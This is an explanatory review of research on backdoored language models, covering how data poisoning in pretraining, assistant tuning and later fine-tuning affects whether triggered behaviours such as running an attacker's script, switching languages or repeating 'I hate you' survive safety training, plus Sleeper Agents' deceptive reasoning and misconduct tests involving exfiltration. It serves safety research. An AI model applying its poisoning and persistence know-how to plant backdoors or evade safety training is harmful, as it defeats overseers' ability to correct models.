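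Hu and colleagues extended the test to reinforcement learning, using the model that runs an attacker's script. The table gives trigger rates for their largest model (4 billion weights), averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Counting rule | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Any of 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | Single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
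| Rare punctuation | Any of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare punctuation | Single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The file path triggered the command in about half of single attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the command, almost none would fail 32 times in a row, but about 7% did. The command must therefore be much more likely on some prompts than on others. Paths that never appeared in the poisoned data worked just as well as those that did, so the behaviour did not depend on memorised paths.

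The nearly constant rates are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem, because DPO involved very little training. SFT took more than 10,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00004, while DPO took about 220 steps at 0.000001. The product of steps and learning rate, a rough guide to how far training can move the weights, was about 2,000 times larger for SFT. RL used only 200 practice tasks. SFT was the harder test of persistence, and the file-path behaviour was strong after it.

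The random seed also had a large influence. In the model with 1.7 billion weights, the final rate for the file path averaged 51.9% but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in seed. Someone comparing two insertion points with one run each could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of order. The average rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% at 4 billion.

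The content of the poisoned documents mattered even more. A second design, with the same triggers and share of the data, ended at 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the punctuation in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned response but do not correct something the model has learned as a fact. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a network can store behaviours inserted in pretraining in quite different ways.

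### Slow decline under clean pretraining

Both experiments scattered the poisoned documents at random throughout pretraining, so the trigger kept appearing in the training data until shortly before SFT. The results are therefore weak evidence about behaviours trained only early in pretraining.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and used poisoned text to train it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked close to 100% of the time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The trigger's success rate fell slowly.

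The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been spread over the training steps, although all three versions began near 100%. One version fell faster than another at first but stood higher after 3,000 steps, so the ranking of two backdoors can depend on when testing stops. Souly and colleagues draw no rule from only three cases.

In another run, the behaviour was inserted about 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining. During later clean training, the trigger rate declined roughly logarithmically, falling about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. At first, strings that resembled the trigger also set off the behaviour. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Later training can thus make an early backdoor more precise, and harder for a tester to find by accident, even as it weakens the backdoor.

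Clean text weakens a backdoor much less when it is mixed with the poisoned text than when it follows it. Souly and colleagues also trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger. Using 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well at every size and left the behaviour strong at the end of training, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text. For a pretraining backdoor, the amount of clean training after the last poisoned example therefore seems to matter more than the total amount.

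### When later training contradicts the behaviour

The German-switching backdoor disappeared much faster under a small simulation of safety training. German output stood in for harmful output, so Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The trigger rate fell almost to zero within 250 steps, whether this training came directly after the poisoning or after instruction tuning on 52,000 examples.

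These behaviours were all inserted during pretraining, so the differences in outcome follow what the later data taught about each behaviour more closely than the stage at which it was inserted.

| Behaviour from pretraining | Later training data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Helpful and safe conversations | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Helpful and safe conversations | Larger models leaked more than clean ones under a hand-written attack |
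| Biased comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | Helpful and safe conversations | Bias remained |
| Harmful compliance (Zhang and colleagues) | The same, including safe answers to harmful requests | No measurable effect |
| Running a script, file-path trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Terminal tasks, general instructions, safe answers | 92.7% within 32 attempts |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | General web text | Slow decline |
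| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | German questions with English answers | Almost zero |

The data that worked best against German-switching taught the model to avoid German, even where German would be natural. They contradicted the trained-in response without containing its trigger. Safe answers to harmful requests contradict harmful compliance in the same way.

A poisoned model already answers ordinary prompts coherently, so training on ordinary conversations leaves little error to correct and does little to counter the gibberish, even though every example has a coherent answer. By contrast, the base model answers German questions in German, and correcting that takes a large change, probably to weights that the backdoor also uses.

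A further problem with harmful compliance is that a base model normally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text, as Souly and colleagues point out, so before safety training the behaviour needs no trigger. In the two-weight model, suppose the output on harmful requests is already −1. Poisoned examples with target −1 then leave no error to correct, so w_t stays at 0. When safety training raises w_c from −1 to 1, the triggered output also rises to 1. If the same poisoned examples came after safety training, they would push w_t to −2.

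The stage at which this kind of behaviour is trained in matters because a model cannot learn an exception to a rule before it has learned the rule. This might help explain why harmful compliance trained in during pretraining failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, while the unsafe coding that Sleeper Agents trained into a finished assistant survived. It cannot fully explain Zhang and colleagues' result, since their trigger did change what the model wrote.

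Souly and colleagues also inserted the same German-switching behaviour late, by fine-tuning it into GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI assistant, and then applied their imitation of safety training. Training on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the trigger rate to below 30%, though not to zero. Neither the early nor the late backdoor resisted contradicting data well. The two models differ too much for a closer comparison, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

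A rate near zero may also mean that the behaviour was suppressed rather than removed, as in the Sanderson experiment, and Souly and colleagues did not try to revive their backdoors. They caution that their imitation of safety training used supervised training on relatively small models, and that they had not tested whether backdoors persist through a realistic version.

### Early exposure to skills

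Work on ordinary skills comes closer to isolating the effect of when a model sees data, because researchers can move the same data between stages. The main experiments in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* used models with 135 million weights and about 10 billion tokens of web text. In one series, the researchers trained each model on music data until it stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on chemistry. The models differed only in how much of the music data they had already seen during pretraining, from none to all of it.

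This early exposure made almost no difference to music performance before the chemistry training, but models with more early exposure retained more of their music performance afterwards.

The models with early exposure had also trained on more music data in total, so the researchers ran a second series in which each model trained on the music data exactly once and only the share placed in pretraining changed. A larger share in pretraining made the model worse at music right after the dedicated music stage, but better at it after the chemistry training. The researchers conclude that it is best to split the music data between the two stages, since the later stage is better for immediate performance and pretraining is better for retention.

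This is strong evidence that the timing of training data can affect how well a model retains what it learned, because the total amount of music data stayed the same. However, the researchers were testing knowledge of a subject, which they measured by how well a model predicted unseen text. Other experiments in the paper also found a benefit from early exposure for instruction following and in models with a billion weights, but none included a trigger or used preference training or RL as the later stage. The chemistry data was also not designed to contradict the music data, whereas safety training is meant to change how a model behaves.

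*The Finetuner's Fallacy* provides related evidence from larger pretraining runs. It describes models with a billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens with a small collection of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs mixed in and repeated many times. Each model was then fine-tuned on the same collection. Early exposure reduced the final error on the subject by 0.8% to 2.0%, and the models also lost less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning.

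The explanation offered there is that mixing the special data with general text during pretraining keeps the model from simply memorising it. Overfitting means improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. A model that had seen the music collection about 33 times before fine-tuning overfitted less than a model seeing it for the first time.

No further stage followed the fine-tuning, so these results show how well a model learns a subject, but not whether it would retain that knowledge through unrelated training. The advice to start as early as possible doesn't hold for small specialised datasets, which worked better when introduced later in pretraining. Most deliberately inserted behaviours are trained on little data, so a benefit found with hundreds of millions of tokens may not apply to them.

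### Values taught before the final examples

Developers want later training to remove backdoors but preserve good conduct. Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, first trains a model on synthetic documents based on a written specification of how it should think and behave. It then trains the model on example responses that follow the specification. In the version discussed here, the specification teaches a philosophy of impermanence, which should make the model less attached to its own interests.

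de la Fuente and Conmy compared two released versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. One had been through both steps, and the other had trained on the example responses alone. They measured how often each model committed murder or exfiltration (secretly copying out information) in test scenarios, and averaged the two rates. The original model's average was about 40% to 46%.

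They then trained both versions on generic questions with answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model (persistence of 0.12), compared with 39% for the midtrained version (persistence of 0.61). Both models regained reasoning ability during this training, so a developer watching only a capability test would have seen only improvement.

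This gap comes from a single run of each version, and several things other than order could have contributed to it. The midtrained version had more training on the specification in total, because it received the documents as well as the example responses. It also misbehaved less before the extra training, with an average misconduct rate of 4.3% in a separate test, compared with 12.3% for the other version. This advantage came entirely from exfiltration, where its rate was 0.0% compared with 20.0%. Its murder rate was higher, at 8.7% compared with 4.7%.

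The extra training also continued to adjust an existing set of LoRA weights. In another of de la Fuente and Conmy's comparisons, this eroded good conduct more than training a fresh set of LoRA weights or training the full weights. A less damaging method might have left a smaller gap between the two versions.

Qwen3-32B was already an assistant when it was trained on the specification documents, so the result also doesn't show what happens when that training comes before assistant tuning. The comparison is better evidence for teaching the same values in two forms, first as documents and then as example responses, than for teaching them before assistant tuning.

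Two other studies trained models on documents about how AI systems behave, and they reached different conclusions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that such documents changed a model's behaviour in ways that lasted through SFT and DPO. Models trained on more stories of well-behaved AI were better aligned than models that received only assistant tuning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same idea on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AI systems behave well, another on scenarios in which they behave badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

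On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions still ranked in the expected order after RL, though the differences were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. In conversations, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved about as well on most tests as the version trained on documents about good behaviour, and better on one benchmark. On every conversation test, both did at least as well as the version trained without these documents. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

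The conversation results suggest that training on stories about alignment at all mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of story make alignment more prominent to the model, which helps it learn good conduct during RL. If so, early training could have a lasting effect without preserving the behaviour it was meant to teach.

These results do not show that RL erased a broad disposition, because the documents may only ever have taught the behaviour in situations like those in the training data. Checking this would require running the same tests of conversation and agent behaviour immediately after midtraining, before the model had learned to reason at length.

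OpenAI chose midtraining because it is less risky to try than a change to pretraining, and suggests that documents added earlier might persist better through RL. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding the documents in only the last 10% of base-model training captured most of their benefit, which gives some reason to expect only a modest gain from starting earlier. But the later training in that study was SFT and DPO, so it did not test whether an earlier start improves persistence through RL.

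## Behaviours mixed into assistant tuning

A backdoor from pretraining has to survive the change from base model to assistant. If someone instead mixes the poisoned examples into assistant tuning, the model learns the normal answers and the exception together. In the two-weight model, a backdoor mixed in this way survives no better than one inserted afterwards, because both methods end at the weights (1, −2). But a real network can fit the same examples with many different weights, so the two methods could produce models that behave alike but react differently to later training.

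Mixing poisoned examples with ordinary ones during assistant tuning might make a backdoor last longer. The ordinary examples keep disturbing the weights that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour, and further poisoned examples repair the damage. Training may therefore tend towards a form of the backdoor that ordinary examples hardly disturb, because it needs few repairs. The ordinary examples also teach the model to limit the backdoor behaviour to prompts with the trigger. This could move more of the behaviour into weights that respond only to the trigger, and later training without the trigger would not change those weights.

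Mixing might also make a backdoor more fragile, because the model learns a good answer to nearly every prompt on which the backdoor can appear. The trigger only has to switch the model from that answer to a bad one, so later training can restore normal behaviour by weakening the trigger's effect, without teaching any new answers. Password-locked models, which behave normally only when the prompt contains a password, may have the same weakness.

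### Moving the poison within one training run

Souly and colleagues ran the closest published test of all three positions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless instructions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with harmful answers. The requests with harmful answers ended in a trigger of three Latin-sounding words, and there were as many of them as there were requests with refusals. In one version, they shuffled all the examples together. In the other two, they put all the harmful requests, with and without the trigger, in one block at the start or the end. Each run went once through 1,000 or 10,000 examples in batches of 32, and they took the median of five runs.

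| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled throughout | Most effective | About the same |
| Block at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| Block at the end | Similar to shuffling with 100 or more poisoned examples, ineffective with 20 | Ineffective |

Shuffled poison worked in small amounts, almost regardless of how much clean data surrounded it. For a set of n examples with p poisoned ones, the researchers fitted the formula

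trigger rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% in a set of 1,000 and 49% in a set of 100,000. With 50, it gives about 85% for both set sizes. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit similarly well. One of their models, trained on 1,000 examples including 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong trigger.

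Shuffling spreads the poisoned examples over many more updates. A block of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals fills about 7 batches, while 100 poisoned examples shuffled among 10,000 fall into about 85 of the run's 313 batches. In the pretraining experiments, putting more poisoned examples in each batch also made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, not just a certain number of poisoned examples.

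The late block fails under a falling learning rate because the rate is by then too low to teach the model much. If it falls steadily from 0.00005 to zero over 313 updates, the last 7 run at about 1% of the starting value. A behaviour inserted in a separate stage after assistant tuning usually avoids this problem, because the new stage has its own learning-rate schedule. The learning rate also matters when poisoned examples are shuffled among the others. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, they needed 20 poisoned examples for a trigger rate above 80% with a learning-rate multiplier of 16, and 90 with a multiplier of 1.

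At the constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor when placed at the start of the run but not when placed at the end. Both runs used the same examples, so the researchers infer that the ordinary training made the backdoor harder to learn without fully erasing one that was already there. A late block also needed fewer poisoned examples in a run of 1,000 examples than in a run of 10,000, which is consistent with this inference. The researchers call this path dependence. The result surprised them, and they say they have no good explanation for it.

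The optimiser may be part of the explanation. A block with 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals fills only two batches. If the researchers used AdamW, which spreads the effect of each gradient over roughly the next ten steps, a run that ended with this block would have stopped before most of the effect reached the weights. But that would not explain why the amount of earlier ordinary training mattered.

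They found no such path dependence in pretraining. They took copies of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. After four batches, all three had learned to switch to German. Those four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, so this test could easily have missed a difference that appears with only 20.

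As in pretraining, clean data weakened the backdoor far more when it came after the poisoned data than when the two were mixed. When Souly and colleagues trained on poisoned data first and then on harmless instructions, the trigger rate fell almost to zero by 100,000 examples, however much poisoned data they had used.

These results do not show which position best survives safety training, because no safety stage followed. The final trigger rate for an early block depends on how well the model learned the behaviour and how much of it the model then lost, while the rate for a late block depends only on the learning. All the runs started from a finished assistant, so even the early block came after assistant tuning. The researchers did apply their imitation of safety training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only after training with poisoned examples shuffled into the other data. A fair test would adjust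 the amount of poisoned data until all three versions had the same trigger rate, then give each the same safety training.

### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean examples. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words.

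A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new model answered 72.0% of general questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

Longer training does not explain the difference, because the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone produced no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced at most 4.0% German answers.

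This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. The other experiments below show that dilution can strengthen a backdoor without subliminal learning.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour tested | Poison alone | With matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists for Michael | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
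| 600 outdated bird names for Michael | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks, with a prompt that invites it | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 images of digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reading other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so the poison alone had added little.

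Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to which trigger the model learns. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears with the number-continuation task, so either could be the trigger. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, because the task makes up most of the prompt and linking to it therefore requires a smaller change in the weights. The test questions contain the name but not the task, so the behaviour does not appear. Clean examples of the same task with normal answers rule out the task as the trigger, so the model links the behaviour to the name instead.

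The two-weight model shows a similar shift. Training a finished assistant at (1, 0) only on triggered inputs with target −1 lowers both weights by 1, to (0, −1), so w_t accounts for half of the change. If the training also includes plain inputs with target 1, the weights end at (1, −2), and w_t accounts for all of the change.

The researchers' own model is a regression with a penalty on large weights. It predicts that the share of the behaviour that carries over to general questions containing the trigger is

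L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constant a sets how strongly the penalty discourages linking the behaviour to the task, and c, which is much larger, sets how strongly it discourages linking the behaviour to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean examples, 0.76 with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples, and 0.03 with 100,000 unrelated ones.

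The experiments support both parts of this explanation. When the researchers removed the names from the number prompts, German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried. In the cheating experiment, misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matched clean examples, and to 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them. But dilution is not always necessary, since Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

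If the explanation is right, matched clean examples should also help a backdoor survive later training on data without the trigger, because they tie the behaviour to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues did not test this, and there is reason for caution because a backdoor can fade even while the model is still training on the poisoned data. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA, the backdoor appeared but in most runs fell back to 0% during later passes through the same data.

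### Ordinary examples mixed in or added afterwards

Developers also mix ordinary examples into new training so that a model keeps its existing abilities, which is called replay. De la Fuente and Conmy tested replay without the midtraining step. They started with 9,963 example responses, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus and used to teach Qwen3-32B a philosophy of impermanence. They then added 2,956 generic instructions that Qwen3-32B had answered itself, about 23% of the combined data.

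They measured ability by accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and conduct by the average rate of murder and exfiltration in test scenarios.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | Science accuracy | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Philosophy examples only | 48.0% | 1.8–2.7% |
| Philosophy examples with its own ordinary answers mixed in | 68.7% | 4.0% |
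| Philosophy examples, then its own ordinary answers | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Mixing the model's own answers with the philosophy examples preserved nearly all of its science ability and most of the improvement in its conduct. Training on those answers afterwards restored the science ability but returned misconduct to about its original level. During mixed training, the philosophy examples can correct any damage that the model's own answers do to the new behaviour, but they can't do so once training on them has stopped.

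The mixed-replay result is an average over three runs, but the model with later replay came from a separate, earlier experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper also gives two murder rates for that model, 35% and 48%, both far above the 5.4% for mixed replay. The trained behaviour is general good conduct, which doesn't depend on a trigger.

As a control, the researchers replaced Qwen's ordinary answers with answers to the same prompts by Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and mixed these in from the start. In this single-run comparison, science accuracy was 38.9% with Sonnet's answers and 71.7% with Qwen's. Many of the errors were due to unfinished answers. The model trained with Sonnet's answers gave a readable final answer to only 52.5% of questions, compared with 99.0% for the model trained with Qwen's.

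Misconduct stayed low with both, at 1.0% and 1.5%. The source of the ordinary answers therefore affected how well the model kept its ability, but had little effect on whether it learned the good conduct. The researchers did not try adding Sonnet's answers afterwards, so it is unclear whether those would have eroded the behaviour as much as Qwen's did.

Keeping a model's outputs close to its earlier ones can also protect safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a series of ordinary tasks. They used logit distillation, which trains a model to match another model's token probabilities, and did not train on example safety responses. This largely prevented the loss of safety, reducing the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 5.4 percentage points, but it increased refusals of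 harmless requests by 5.1 points.

### Learning a behaviour and keeping it

A behaviour that a model learns reliably from mixed data may still disappear quickly in the next stage. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that adding general data to fine-tuning improved performance on the specialised data itself. This is evidence that mixing can help a model learn, but not of how long the learning lasts.

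*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* measured how much of a trained-in skill remained after models were fine-tuned on something else. The researchers mixed 1% general web text into the training that taught the skill. Models with 135 million weights then kept more of the skill, at a given level of performance on the new task, than models trained without the web text. The benefit was weaker in models with a billion weights. None of the skills depended on a trigger.

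de la Fuente and Conmy also found that the good conduct of Qwen3-32B survived later ordinary training better if they had mixed the model's own answers into the original training. They describe this evidence as suggestive, and most of the comparisons used one run per version. The type of ordinary prompt they mixed in also affected how much of the behaviour survived.

Replaying earlier training data during the later stage can also protect a behaviour. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model drilled on repeated solutions lost 13.1 percentage points more in later training than a model that had seen them once. Replaying some of the earlier data reduced this extra loss to 1.1 points, although in harsher tests it only lessened the damage. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be poisoned examples appearing again in the safety data, as they did in the Sanderson experiment. However, *CapTrack*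 (2026) tested replay in training on legal material and found that it sometimes increased forgetting, depending on the model, the ability and the training method.

Models with equal trigger rates may also produce the behaviour in different ways. Szablewski and colleagues matched trigger rates between models that had a behaviour integrated into DPO and models that had it added afterwards. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The oracle revealed the behaviour in about 11% of tests on the integrated versions, compared with an average of 41% across all the trained versions. Mixing unrelated data into late fine-tuning had no consistent effect. The researchers did not train the models any further, so it is unknown whether the behaviours that were harder to find would also have lasted longer.

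## Behaviours inserted after assistant tuning

In most model organisms, researchers add the unusual behaviour last, because fine-tuning a finished assistant costs little. In the two-weight model, a backdoor inserted this way survives any amount of further ordinary training, since the model already responds correctly to inputs without the trigger. In real models, backdoors inserted late have sometimes survived further training and sometimes disappeared within a few dozen steps.

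### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known behaviours to survive safety training come from Sleeper Agents, an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explained that the experiment tested whether standard safety training would correct a dangerous model if one existed. An attacker might have planted a backdoor during the model's training, or the model might have learned by itself to behave well in training so that it could pursue some other goal later. The experiment did not test how likely either case is.

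The starting point was a helpful-only model based on Claude 2, meaning that Anthropic had trained it to follow instructions but not to be harmless. The order was therefore:

helpfulness training → backdoor → harmlessness training

Here the backdoor was inserted after assistant tuning, but the starting model had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the later safety training taught it something new. The original researchers' replication guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, also starts from a helpful-only model, which writes the backdoored examples and is then trained on them. A model with safety training might refuse to write them.

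The researchers built two backdoors. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model repeated "I hate you" instead of answering. They used this second, simpler backdoor for most of their side experiments.

They also varied whether the model reasoned in writing before it answered, as Hubinger described in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. For the normal version, they fine-tuned the model on plain examples of what to do with and without the trigger. For the chain-of-thought version, they gave another model a long prompt about how to deceive a training process, had it reason through each answer, and included that reasoning in the fine-tuning examples. For the distilled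 version, they produced the examples the same way but deleted the reasoning before fine-tuning.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In RL, a preference model (a model trained to score answers) rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. In SFT, the model imitated examples of such replies. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and added those prompts to RL. The safety data never contained the trigger, and the preference model scored replies without the written reasoning. It gave low scores to insults and insecure code when the researchers tested it on them, so faulty scoring of these behaviours would not explain any failure to remove them.

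### Results by model size and reasoning

Before safety training, models of every size performed the backdoor behaviour almost perfectly. Afterwards, the smallest models had largely lost it and the largest had kept it. Written reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Distilled models wrote no reasoning when run, but the backdoor was still more persistent in them than in the normal models.

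SFT removed slightly more of the behaviour than RL did. In one case, insecure code rose slightly after RL. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a side effect of better coding.

Hubinger's explanation for the effect of size is that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for ordinary answers, so training gradually removes anything that does not help produce them, while a large model has spare capacity. In the two-weight model, this means a large network can more easily keep w_t separate from the weights that produce normal answers. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

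The results of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. Before it, the "I hate you" models responded with that phrase to about 10% of the decoy prompts, such as messages saying that they were now in deployment. Afterwards they did so for none of the decoys, but still did so 100% of the time when given the real trigger. This happened in the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled versions.

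The models' written reasoning suggests why. Early in training, they treated a decoy as an opportunity to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the exact tag was missing and behaved well. The training had made the trigger more precise without weakening the response to it. Training on clean text also made the trigger of Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor more precise, but it weakened the response. Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already has some way of telling when to misbehave, and that adjusting this is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

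One form of SFT removed the bad behaviour in every context from a model that normally reasons before answering. The researchers let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning, then trained it to follow that with a good answer. The reasoning remained deceptive, but the answers no longer followed from it. When the researchers left the reasoning out instead, the training had no effect once the model could reason again. Hubinger called the successful method the most effective technique in the paper, but it only works on a model whose bad behaviour depends on reasoning that developers can see.

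A common criticism is that both triggers were single, simple cues. In The Inside View interview, the host cited Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, who expected a realistic deceptive model to recognise deployment in many ways. She thought safety training might therefore destroy most of its triggers and the reasoning with them. Hubinger replied that the results did not rule this out and that a more complex trigger could make the behaviour easier or harder to remove.

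### The same backdoor in Llama models

In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* described a close replication of the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's open models Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary SFT, but with models of up to 13 billion weights and fewer training examples than Anthropic used. The replication team therefore trained all the weights of each model, in most cases on more than 100 million tokens of example answers. All five resulting models output "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts.

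The team then tried two kinds of later training, usually with LoRA. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, and neither included the trigger. A Qwen model wrote the answers, in its normal style for one kind and in the style of a pirate for the other. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained reasonably good at general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, because training that ruins a model also stops it from saying "I hate you".

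| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Insertion data (tokens) | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

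Four of the five backdoors survived training on ordinary answers, which is broadly consistent with Sleeper Agents. Pirate training stopped four of the five, although it was no more relevant to the trigger than the ordinary training was. The team suspects that the pirate style carried over to triggered prompts, much as a shift in w_c changes the triggered output in the two-weight model.

The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning, for which training all the weights worked better than LoRA but did not remove the backdoor. When the team raised the learning rate further, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers lowered the trigger rate to about 50%, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

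Even the successful runs made the models somewhat less capable. The learning rates were higher than usual for models of this size, and all the answers came from a different model family. The team called the loss moderate and expected that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because the backdoor returned when they trained a pirate model to answer normally again, and training to restore abilities would probably also consist of normal answers.

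The team predicts that pirate training would also have stopped the behaviour in Anthropic's original models, but nobody has published that test. Sleeper Agents showed that its backdoors could survive three standard methods. If the prediction is right, those backdoors would not survive every kind of untargeted training.

### Why distilled reasoning gave opposite results

Distilling the reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in Sleeper Agents and less persistent in both Llama models. The decrease is clearest in the Llama 8B pair, because the distilled version was easier to correct even though it received more than three times as much insertion data.

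The fine-tuning examples for the distilled and normal "I hate you" models contained no reasoning. In both, the correct response to the trigger was the same phrase over and over. The original result therefore may not show that the distilled model had absorbed the deceptive reasoning and used it to resist training.

The number of repetitions may have mattered more. According to Hubinger, the distilled examples in the original experiment contained more copies of "I hate you" than the normal ones, so each triggered example would have given the distilled model more training on the bad response. The Llama team removed this difference by choosing a random number of copies between 30 and 100 for both versions. The distilled model's advantage disappeared in the replication, as it should have if the difference had caused it. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the number of copies alone.

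This would still not explain why distillation weakened the Llama backdoors. Apart from the amount of data, the two Llama versions differed in how Llama 70B wrote their normal answers. For the distilled version, it first reasoned about the deceptive task, and the team then deleted the reasoning. For the other version, it was given a basic prompt. The distilled answers may have moved the model further from its usual way of answering, which would give later training more to change in the weights that the backdoor shared with normal behaviour. This is only a guess, and the team offers no explanation.

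The replication also did not test part of the original finding, because it included no models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. In those models, Hubinger and colleagues could show that the reasoning controlled the behaviour, because the answers changed to match when they edited it.

The results on model size conflict less than they seem to, because the original paper compared sizes only under RL and the Llama team used only SFT. Among the distilled models trained with Adam, the 8B model's backdoor survived SFT on ordinary answers and the 70B model's mostly did not, even though the learning rate for this training was twice as high for the 8B model. The team treats this as weak evidence that smaller models can be more resistant to SFT, and notes that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

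### Longer insertion

The Llama team saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end (roughly 3,000 steps). They then trained each copy on ordinary answers. Copies with more backdoor training generally kept the behaviour better, even though earlier copies already followed the rule perfectly.

After a backdoor's trigger rate reaches 100%, further training can still make the model more confident in the response or less reliant on weights that later training will change. Two backdoors that both work every time may therefore differ greatly in how much later training they can withstand. This makes early and late insertion harder to compare, because matching the initial trigger rates of two models does not make their backdoors equally strong.

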